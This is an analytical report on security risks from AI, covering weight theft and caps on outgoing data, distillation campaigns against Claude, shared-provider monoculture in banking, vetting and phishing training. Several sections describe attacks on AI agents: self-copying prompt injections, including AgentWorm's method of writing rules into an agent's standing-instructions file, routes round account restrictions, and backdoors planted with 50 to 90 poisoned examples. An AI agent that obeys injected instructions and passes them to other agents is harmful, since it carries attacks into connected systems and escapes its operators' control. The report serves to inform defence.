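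RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some considered them very effective and almost free of disruption, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely damage legitimate use. Both can be right, because the answer depends on how much text the model has to send out. Suppose the model's weights take up 1 TB. A research team that needs a billion tokens a day produces 4 GB of output, and with a daily cap of 5 GB a thief would need at least 200 days to copy the weights. But a popular public service that writes a trillion tokens a day sends out 4 TB, and a single cap high enough to serve its customers would allow a thief to copy the weights in six hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the model is much larger than the outputs it has to send, and suggest reducing the outputs, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from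 its answers.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft from a leading AI company was of files about computing infrastructure, not model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential plans for the data centres where it trains its models. He uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's own AI chips, its network hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. According to the original indictment, he pasted text into a notes application and saved it as PDF files before uploading it.

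Meanwhile he was looking for business in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a young Chinese company offered to make him chief technology officer, and that in 2023 he founded another company, which promised investors to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said that during one trip to China he had an intern use his identity card at Google to make it look as if he was in the office.

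In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not prove that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. When sentencing Ding for the remaining counts on 1 September, the judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding received one day less than a year in prison, more than the standard range of zero to six months.

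Neither description is reassuring for Google, since the uploads went on for almost a year. A cap on outgoing data would hardly have slowed the uploads. Prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages, or about 6 megabytes as plain text, which could be uploaded in about five seconds under a limit of 100 GB a day spread evenly over the day.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 attack vectors for know-how and point out that some of it can be conveyed in a few lines of code or a brief conversation. Their main remedy is to give each employee only the knowledge the job requires, so that no one can take a complete design. At the higher levels, this slows research because engineers can no longer freely read one another's work.

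### How answers become training data

Distillation doesn't require breaking into a developer's systems. Suppose a developer wants its own model, the student, to write code as well as a leading closed model, the teacher. The developer collects 100,000 programming tasks, sends each one to the teacher as a paying customer, and saves the answers. It may run the code and discard any that fails. The remaining pairs of tasks and answers become a fine-tuning dataset.

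Training then makes each token of the teacher's answer more probable for the student. For an answer of T tokens, the program reduces this average:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | task and earlier tokens)

If the student gave the teacher's next token a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the sum. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11. The student learns to produce similar answers with its own weights, which may be arranged quite differently from the teacher's. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It also fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, which greatly improved their results in mathematics and coding.

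A teacher model can supply reasoning and grades as well as answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that gave the company's model, Claude, a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to that answer. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the student model writes several answers to a task and training makes the best-graded ones more likely. A student trained this way isn't limited to copying the teacher's own answers.

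A stolen copy of a model has all of the original's abilities. A distilled model, which is trained on the original's answers, only approximates the abilities its developer asked about, and it may lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic warns that foreign laboratories could put such abilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, but gives no example of this happening.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

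In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Share of the total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Agents' reasoning, coding, computer use |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |

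Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of other customers. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from IP addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

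Buying answers from a model costs far less than training one. If answers averaged 1,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, 16 million of them would cost $240,000, about 0.3% of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The advisory names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had named. It accuses all six of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

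According to the agencies, the Chinese companies got around the American companies' restrictions by buying access through cloud providers, through services that combine many models and hide the user's identity, and through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If a provider blocked one route, software automatically switched to another.

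### Detection, identity checks and altered answers

Anthropic became suspicious when it received variations of a harmless-looking prompt tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The prompt asked the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain every step. Anthropic's detection software looks for repetition, requests concentrated on a few valuable skills, and accounts that share payment methods or timing. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

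Looking at accounts one by one isn't enough. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average only about 670 each, so a limit of 1,000 per account, of the kind RAND includes in SL3, would have allowed 24 million. Campaigns also spread across providers, so Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other laboratories and cloud companies. The agencies want more of this sharing.

Software that detects fraudulent accounts inevitably flags some honest users. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its software catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 22,800 fraudulent accounts and nearly 100,000 honest ones, so about four out of five flagged users are honest. A start-up testing its product or a researcher with a deadline may send the kind of repetitive, high-volume requests that the software looks for.

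Identity checks make fraudulent accounts more expensive, but a reseller can pay real people to open accounts, so the checks do more to raise the price of a distillation campaign than to prevent it. Anthropic has tightened them for student accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that distillers used most. Legitimate users of these routes are also the most likely to be burdened by delays and paperwork.

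The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less as training data. This is riskier for honest users than blocking them, because a blocked customer knows about it and can complain, while a customer who receives subtly worse code may put it into a product. With the numbers above, nearly 100,000 honest accounts would get altered answers. Distillers may suffer less, since the agencies report that they already check answers for signs of such countermeasures. A distiller can ask the same question from several accounts and discard the answer that doesn't fit, a check that ordinary users don't make.

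Alterations that leave the answer correct, such as withholding the detailed reasoning, would be safer, though withholding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest users to check the answer. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was developing safeguards meant to make outputs less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers, but it published no test results. Until such results exist, altering answers makes sense only for accounts that the provider has very strong evidence against, and it could simply close those accounts.

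### How much distillation explains

In April 2026, a White House memo accused mainly Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accused and has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China. It argues that people see Chinese progress as proof that the restrictions have failed only because they don't know how much of that progress comes from American models. That may be true, but the argument also serves Anthropic's interests, and Anthropic described its evidence but did not publish the underlying records. OpenAI has a similar interest and has made similar accusations. The agencies have their own sources but serve a government that is competing with China. Qian, a commentator quoted by ASIS International, says that such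 beliefs shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

Anthropic's argument is weak where it claims that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so restricting chips also restricts distillation. Claude generates its answers on chips that Anthropic uses. A rival needs its own chips to train on those answers, but fine-tuning on 16 billion tokens takes far less computing than pretraining on trillions. The argument is stronger for reinforcement learning, where the model being trained has to generate huge numbers of its own attempts.

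Anthropic says that the laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, while the agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development. The quantities don't support the agencies' stronger claim for the models as a whole, because billions of tokens can't replace the trillions needed for pretraining. But they could account for much of what a model learns afterwards, such as the skills the campaigns targeted: coding, using tools and reasoning step by step. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, 1% of Anthropic's total, would be a sizeable addition to a fine-tuning dataset of 800,000 examples.

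The advisory's account of DeepSeek also contains inconsistent dates. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, and list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. Those two were released in August and September 2025, long after R1 came out early that year. DeepSeek later updated both V3 and R1, which could explain some of the other entries on the list, but not how it used these two by mid-2025. For Moonshot, the list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download. Such errors are a reason not to rely on the advisory for how much each model drew on each source, though they don't disprove the campaigns.

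The best evidence of how much distillation helps would be a comparison between a Chinese model trained with American outputs and the same model trained without them, which only the laboratories could provide. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports an argument by Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, that distilled models' abilities may not last as American companies get better at blocking access. A rougher test is therefore whether the accused laboratories fall behind, as they should if he is right. If they keep pace, either distillation mattered less than the agencies claim or the laboratories have found undetected resellers.

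## How one compromise becomes a systemic failure

If fraudsters get past one bank's fraud detector, that bank loses money, but its customers can open accounts elsewhere and other banks can lend it cash. Neither remedy works if most banks are in trouble at once. One compromise can spread that far when many institutions use the same model or provider, when their automated systems react to each other, or when the attack copies itself from system to system.

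### Ten banks and one provider

Suppose ten banks each run their own fraud detector, and each detector has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year, independently of the others. The expected number of banks whose detector fails is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year. If all ten banks instead buy the service from one provider that also has a 1% chance of failing, the expected number is still 0.1, but either all ten banks lose their detector or none does.

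| | Ten separate systems | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one bank fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |
| Expected damage, if N failures cost N² | 0.109 | 1 |

Sharing a provider makes failures rarer but much worse. Each bank's own risk is 1% whether or not it shares a provider, so no bank has a reason of its own to avoid the popular one. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a general version of this problem, which Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised in 2021. A shared scoring rule can look best to every institution that uses it and still leave society worse off, because its errors affect them all at once.

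In the last row of the table, damage is assumed to grow with the square of N, the number of banks that fail, so one failure does 1 unit of damage and ten do 100. For ten separate systems, each with a 1% chance of failing, the expected damage is the variance of N plus the square of its mean, or 10 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.1² = 0.109. For a shared provider with a probability p of failing, the expected damage is 100p. The two are equal when p is 0.109%, so the provider has to be about nine times safer than each separate system to be no worse. With forty banks, it has to be about 29 times safer.

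How safe the provider has to be depends heavily on how damage is assumed to grow with the number of failures. If ten failures do only ten times as much damage as one, an equally safe provider is good enough, but if damage grows with the cube of the number of failures, the provider has to be about 78 times safer.

A shared supplier can cause this kind of failure even without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. An attacker who controlled such an update could also send it at the worst moment. Even a provider that catches an intruder early may have to shut down its service while it investigates, cutting off customers whose data the intruder never touched.

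Poisoned data can spread much less visibly among organizations that depend on the same data or systems. Hershkovitz points out that people may never see the original false material, only a search result or recommendation from a system that has absorbed it. Two agencies could therefore agree on a false assessment without knowing they had both relied on the same source.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

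Buying models from ten companies would help the ten banks only if the models fail on different inputs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

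Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Such similarities weaken a common safeguard, having a second model check the first. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. They also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interviews when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' rankings were random and independent.

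*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These figures probably overstate how similar the models are. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

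In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise the broader objection that models can get the same questions wrong because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 90% of easy questions right and 50% of hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of both. Each model is wrong 30% of the time, so if their errors were independent across the test, both would be wrong on 9% of questions. Instead, both are wrong on 13%, because both do badly on the hard half, even if neither has influenced the other.

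When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty in the same kind of leaderboard data, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that all the models share makes a question look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed almost uncorrelated, and the correlation appeared only after they added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues conclude that they can't yet tell whether the models really are alike.

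A joint failure does the ten banks the same damage whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the models share flaws from similar training data, a bank can look for one trained differently, but if some frauds are just hard to recognise, changing provider won't help. All these tests measured ordinary mistakes, so they are only indirect evidence of whether an input designed to fool one company's model would fool another's.

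### Automated systems reacting to each other

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within minutes, the Dow Jones index fell about 1%, and the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost about $136 billion in value. The AP and the White House denied the report, and prices recovered almost as quickly as they had fallen. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported Syria's government, claimed responsibility.

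The hackers didn't need access to any trading system, because some trading programs scan the news and can sell within a fraction of a second. Others react to falling prices by selling or by withdrawing their offers to buy, which makes each further sale move the price more. People sold too, and it is hard to say how much of the fall each group caused.

Suppose bad news cuts share prices by 1%, and each fall triggers automatic sales that cause a further fall f times as large. The total fall is 1% / (1 − f), which is 2% when f = 0.5 and 10% when f = 0.9. If f reaches 1, prices keep falling until something other than the automatic sales stops them, such as buying by investors who think shares have become cheap.

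The AP report was easy to disprove because reporters were already at the White House, but a forged document about a bank's hidden losses might take days to disprove. Depositors' AI agents could empty their accounts long before then. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a warning from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments. This could happen even if every system did what its owner intended.

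Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated a similar run on a mutual fund, with AI agents deciding whether to sell their shares. Some agents used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning, and they all sold even when the fund was sound. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which an agent that loses money by staying in the fund stops trying that option and so never learns that it usually pays.

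Agents based on language models never sold when the fund was sound. When its condition was middling, their decisions varied and were hard to predict. So with the same goals and conditions, a run occurred with one kind of AI but not the other. But the simulated market was very simple, and real trading firms can override their programs.

### Instructions that copy themselves

A prompt injection usually affects the agent that reads it. A self-copying one also tells the agent to pass the instruction on to other agents. Whether it spreads widely depends on how many others each infected agent infects on average, a number that epidemiologists call R. If an agent passes the instruction to 20 others before someone stops it, and each of those has a 3% chance of obeying and passing it on, R is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6.

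If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out. One infected agent leads to an average of 1 / (1 − R) infections in total, counting itself, which is 2.5 for R = 0.6 and 10 for R = 0.9. If R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of new agents to infect. With R = 2, ten rounds produce about 2,000 infections.

In the prompt-injection competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the agent. These rates suggest that for R to reach 1, an infected agent would have to contact about 200 of the most resistant agents, or 12 of the least resistant. The real numbers are probably higher, because the attacks in the competition didn't have to copy themselves and contestants could tailor each one to the conversation. But an infected agent can try the same target repeatedly, which could lower them.

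According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), an earlier experiment, Morris II, showed that self-copying prompts could spread through applications built on language models. Another experiment, Prompt Infection, spread instructions directly between models working together. The 2026 study found that letting an agent read something can be more dangerous than letting it write, because the agent may obey what it reads. People protecting data from tampering usually assume the reverse.

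*AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that makes the infection permanent. The agents in the experiment keep standing instructions in a file that the software loads at the start of every session. The attacker uses a message to get an agent to add new rules to this file, and the attack retries automatically if the first attempt fails. Deleting the message no longer helps after that, because the next session starts with the new rules. One of these rules makes the agent attach the whole attack to its messages in channels shared with other agents.

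On one of the routes tested, the model had to write out the attack in its own words. The rewording gets past a filter that looks for an exact text, but it also garbles the instruction, which limits how far it can spread without the attacker's help. Suppose each infection causes two more at first, and each round of rewriting cuts that number by a fifth. It falls below 1 in the fifth round, and the outbreak ends after about 22 infections.

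The 2026 TanStack worm showed that self-spreading attacks can reach the AI supply chain in practice, but it spread through ordinary malicious code rather than prompts. Evidence that attacks can spread from agent to agent through prompts alone still comes mainly from experiments.

### What financial authorities reported in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, examined whether those authorities would notice such dangers building up. Its report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, draws on 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many authorities asked firms about their use of outside AI providers, but few collected any data on whether AI was making firms' market decisions more alike. The FSB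 found that financial institutions appeared to make only limited use of generative AI for critical functions.

In April 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, similarly told Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks could grow quickly (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

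By November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) was describing AI agents and open-weight models as making cyber and operational risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability". It says that shared technologies and providers are deepening the connections between firms, and that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control groups of interacting agents. According to Business Quarter, though, the Financial Policy Committee still considered agents' use in systemically important functions to be limited.

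The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), another UK regulator, had published a survey in October with more detail on agents. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) says the survey's detailed findings come from 105 firms and don't describe the whole sector.

| Kind of agent | Share of firms using it |
|---|---|
| Supports decisions that people control | 80% |
| Acts within set restrictions | 46% |
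| Has conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Has broad autonomy | 2% |

The last figure is equivalent to about two firms. But the number of firms is a poor measure of systemic risk, because one large bank could move more money than dozens of small ones, and several firms' agents may run on the same model.

In October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published 12 recommended practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the FSB dropped its July advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that AI agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways and disrupt connected systems. The FSB also lists risks of not adopting AI, such as being worse at detecting cyber attacks.

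### Diversity and segmentation

If two independent providers each serve five of the ten banks and each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all ten banks fail drops from 1% to 0.01%. Expected damage, measured by the square of the number of banks that fail, drops from 1 to about 0.5. With five providers serving two banks each, it is about 0.2.

Organizations can use different models without using worse ones. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites earlier research showing that, for many tasks, several equally accurate models disagree about individual cases. One drawback is that one bank might approve an honest payment that another would reject.

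It is also hard to tell how diverse a set of providers is. The FSB notes that some technology companies now supply both AI models and the infrastructure to run them. A bank might buy two models with different names and find that both stop when one cloud company has a fault.

Diversity slows self-copying attacks too. If R is 2 when all agents use the same model, and the attack works on only one of four equally common models, R falls to 0.5. Segmentation, which divides a system into parts with few connections between them, also slows these attacks. An agent that can message five others instead of 20 has a quarter of the chances to pass an infection on. But agents lose some of the contacts that made them useful, and a person or a slower program has to carry work between the parts.

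A single provider can also give each bank a separate copy of the model with its own access keys, so a stolen key opens only one copy. It can send each update to one bank a day before the others. If the update crashes the detector, one bank fails instead of ten, and the damage is 1 instead of 100. This staged release does little against a backdoor whose trigger the attacker is saving for later, because the first bank will see nothing wrong that day.

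### Trading halts, manual fallback and stress tests

A trading halt breaks the loop in which falling prices cause more sales. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. The fall of about 1% after the false AP tweet was far too small to trigger a halt. A lower threshold would catch smaller falls like this one, but would also interrupt trading on many days when prices fall for good reasons. Investors who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it begins.

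In June 2026 Breeden said officials were considering "circuit breakers or kill switches" for markets disrupted by faulty AI models, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. An attacker who could set off such a switch would have an easy way to close a market, so the switch would need at least as much protection as the trading systems. Halts are harder to use in a bank run, because customers who can't withdraw money may miss a rent payment, and news of the halt could frighten other banks' customers. A short delay on large transfers ordered by AI agents would be less disruptive.

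With manual fallback, people or simpler software take over when the AI system fails. The main difficulty is volume. If the bank handles a million payments a day and has ten analysts who can each review 50, they can check only one payment in 2,000. The bank needs to prepare a simple rule in advance, such as holding only large payments to accounts that the customer has never paid before. The rule must not use the data feed that has failed. The analysts also need practice, because people who have approved a model's decisions for years may no longer judge well without it. If all ten banks plan to switch to the same backup provider, it may not have the capacity to serve them all.

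Fallback also depends on someone noticing the failure. A detector that keeps running but passes stolen accounts is harder to notice than one that crashes, so an exercise that only switches the system off would miss the more difficult case. Hershkovitz recommends that organisations assume some poisoning will occur, prepare procedures for working with uncertain information, and run exercises in which AI outputs are plausible but unreliable.

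A stress test applies the same idea to many firms at once. The Treasury Committee wanted AI-specific tests. Breeden replied that the Bank was using AI scenarios to inform its broader stress tests and working to include them in its cyber and operational tests. A joint government and industry group has published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies. Project Logos, which the Bank runs with the Bank for International Settlements, tests AI portfolio managers in simulated markets to find out when they all start selling together. These exercises can reveal a missing backup or a tendency to herd, but only for the providers and situations their designers included.

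### Are a few large providers safer?

Supporters of large providers can argue that security has high fixed costs. A provider with ten customers can spread the cost of round-the-clock monitoring for intruders across them, while a small bank may have only one security specialist, who can't always be on duty. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, reports that the Bank of England expects advanced AI to shorten the time firms have to fix software flaws, which would favour organisations with large teams.

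The comparison with ten independent systems is also unfair to large providers, because many small systems contain the same packages, as the LiteLLM attack showed, and so aren't really independent. If the correlation between any two banks' failures is 0.3, the expected damage from separate systems rises from 0.109 to 0.376. A shared provider then needs to be only about 2.7 times safer, rather than nine times.

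But a large provider also attracts stronger attackers. An intruder who can reach ten banks through one provider can afford to spend about ten times as much on the attack as on attacking a single bank. On RAND's scale, a tenfold difference in budget separates a major criminal group from a leading state-sponsored one. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that size alone doesn't keep attackers out.

A large provider could well be three times safer than a typical small bank's own system, but nine times is much harder to believe without evidence. Customers can't easily get that evidence, because providers rarely publish how often attacks on them succeed. UK regulators can oversee suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability, but only once the Treasury designates them as "critical third parties". The rules date from November 2024, but by April 2026 the Treasury had designated none.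 Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The government expected to make its first decisions before the end of the year but wouldn't name the companies it was considering.

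## Measures that depend on people and organisations

At a bank that uses AI to detect fraud, someone has to decide who may retrain the system, and someone has to notice when its answers go wrong. Attackers often target these people instead of the software. Organisations can take protective measures before they give anyone access, while people work, and after an attack has succeeded. Researchers have run large experiments on security training and on how people use AI advice, but there is much less evidence on vetting and two-person approval.

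### Vetting and access rules

Vetting is meant to keep dishonest people away from valuable systems, but it can only use what an organisation can find out in advance. NCSC-IE describes a scenario where a disgruntled employee of an electricity grid operator alters records of past consumption. The operator's AI then forecasts demand incorrectly, causing power cuts in some areas and overloads in others. If the grievance arose after the employee was hired, a background check at hiring wouldn't help, but limiting the employee to read-only access to the records would.

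Screening also makes many mistakes when the people it looks for are rare. In 2003 the US National Research Council worked through an example of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. A lie-detector test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed two lie-detector tests while he was spying. There seems to be no comparable study of vetting at AI companies.

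Data labellers, who write or mark training examples, are often short-term contractors whom the developer never meets. Hershkovitz lists them as one route for data poisoning. Suppose 1,000 contractors each write 100 examples for a fine-tuning dataset. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, so one dishonest contractor could supply enough. A limit of 20 examples per person would prevent this, but the developer would need 5,000 contractors and a way to stop one person from opening several accounts.

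If contractors only choose between fixed labels, the developer can give each item to three people and take the majority answer, which triples the cost of labelling. If 2% of the contractors are dishonest and the developer assigns items at random, the dishonest contractors control the labels of about 0.12% of items, compared with 2% when one person labels each item.

### Exclusion by nationality

A laboratory that vets staff strictly can lose some of its best people. US security clearances normally require citizenship, and many AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. MacroPolo, an American research group, found that 38% of leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those from China have since become citizens, but a citizens-only rule would still exclude many people, and some of them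 would go to work for a competitor.

Foreign ties can matter, because a government can threaten an employee's relatives. But nationality is a crude measure of that risk, and screening by nationality would not have excluded Aldrich Ames, an American who spied for the Soviet Union. Google could have caught Linwei Ding by monitoring his conduct, since he uploaded files to a personal account for a year. Monitoring conduct also treats all employees alike, though few people like being monitored.

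Suspicion of a whole group does wider harm. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and roughly six in ten had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists were probably more likely to answer the survey, so the true share may be lower.

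Secrecy can also weaken security. An outside user reported the LiteLLM malware, and an outside researcher warned Cline about its agent. A laboratory that shows outsiders less of its work will get fewer such warnings.

### Two-person approval

Two-person approval stops a dishonest or deceived employee from making a dangerous change alone. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about something else. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's standing instructions without authorisation by bypassing its review process, which the company's systems did not prevent.

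The software should refuse a change until a second person approves it from a separate account. That person also has to read the request, because if they read only one in ten and approve the rest unread, a dishonest colleague has at least a 90% chance of getting a harmful change through. It helps to require approval for only a few actions, such as copying weights, changing training data or releasing a model. Armed forces have long used this two-person rule for nuclear weapons, but there is little public evidence on how much theft or sabotage it prevents in companies.

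### Security training

Many break-ins begin with phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Most large organisations train their staff to recognise these emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this training works at UC San Diego Health, a large American health system.

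The health system randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups of about 3,950 and sent them one fake phishing email in each of eight months in 2023. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked the link landed on a training page. The page gave either general advice or advice about that particular email, as text or as interactive questions. In the fifth group, the control, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

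Trained employees failed the phishing tests 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The content of the email mattered far more. 1.8% of recipients clicked the link in a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked the link in one about vacation policy. Over the eight-month study, 56% of employees clicked at least one phishing link.

An attacker often needs only one click. If an email fools 10% of people and the attacker sends it to 20 employees who each decide independently, at least one will click 88% of the time. If training lowers the 10% to 8.3%, the attacker still gets a click 82% of the time.

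More than half of the visits to training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of sessions. Those who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking again than those who had started one without finishing it. But more careful people may also be more likely to finish, so the training may not explain the whole difference. The compulsory annual course didn't seem to help, as employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier.

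These results come from one employer's courses, and better courses might do more. But Ho and colleagues also describe a 15-month study of 14,000 employees at another organisation, which found no benefit from training and some signs of harm.

Email filters alone can't stop phishing. UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month, and HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) estimates that roughly 15,000 malicious ones, or about two for every three employees, could get past a filter that works 99.9% of the time.

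Limiting the damage when employees fall for phishing looks like a better investment than giving them more training. A hardware login key responds only to the genuine website, so an employee who is fooled by a copy of the site can't give the login away. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring these keys in early 2017. The keys don't stop employees from installing malware, so companies still need other defences.

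### Human review of AI outputs

Human review should catch a wrong AI output before anyone acts on it, but reviewers can accept a wrong output or reject a correct one. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents that killed three people, partly because the battery crews relied on automated systems that had misidentified the aircraft. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification.

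Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias, or overreliance on automated advice, in about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person decided ten times whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, with 7 or 10 seconds for each decision. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

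People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate AI background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more careful.

Changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, though, because the advice was often right. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a supposedly tested system. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who listens to AI than of who trusts it too much.

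Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The cadets were better at identifying aircraft in practice rounds, but a clear difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Military education may explain the remaining difference, or the academy may select people who are harder to mislead.

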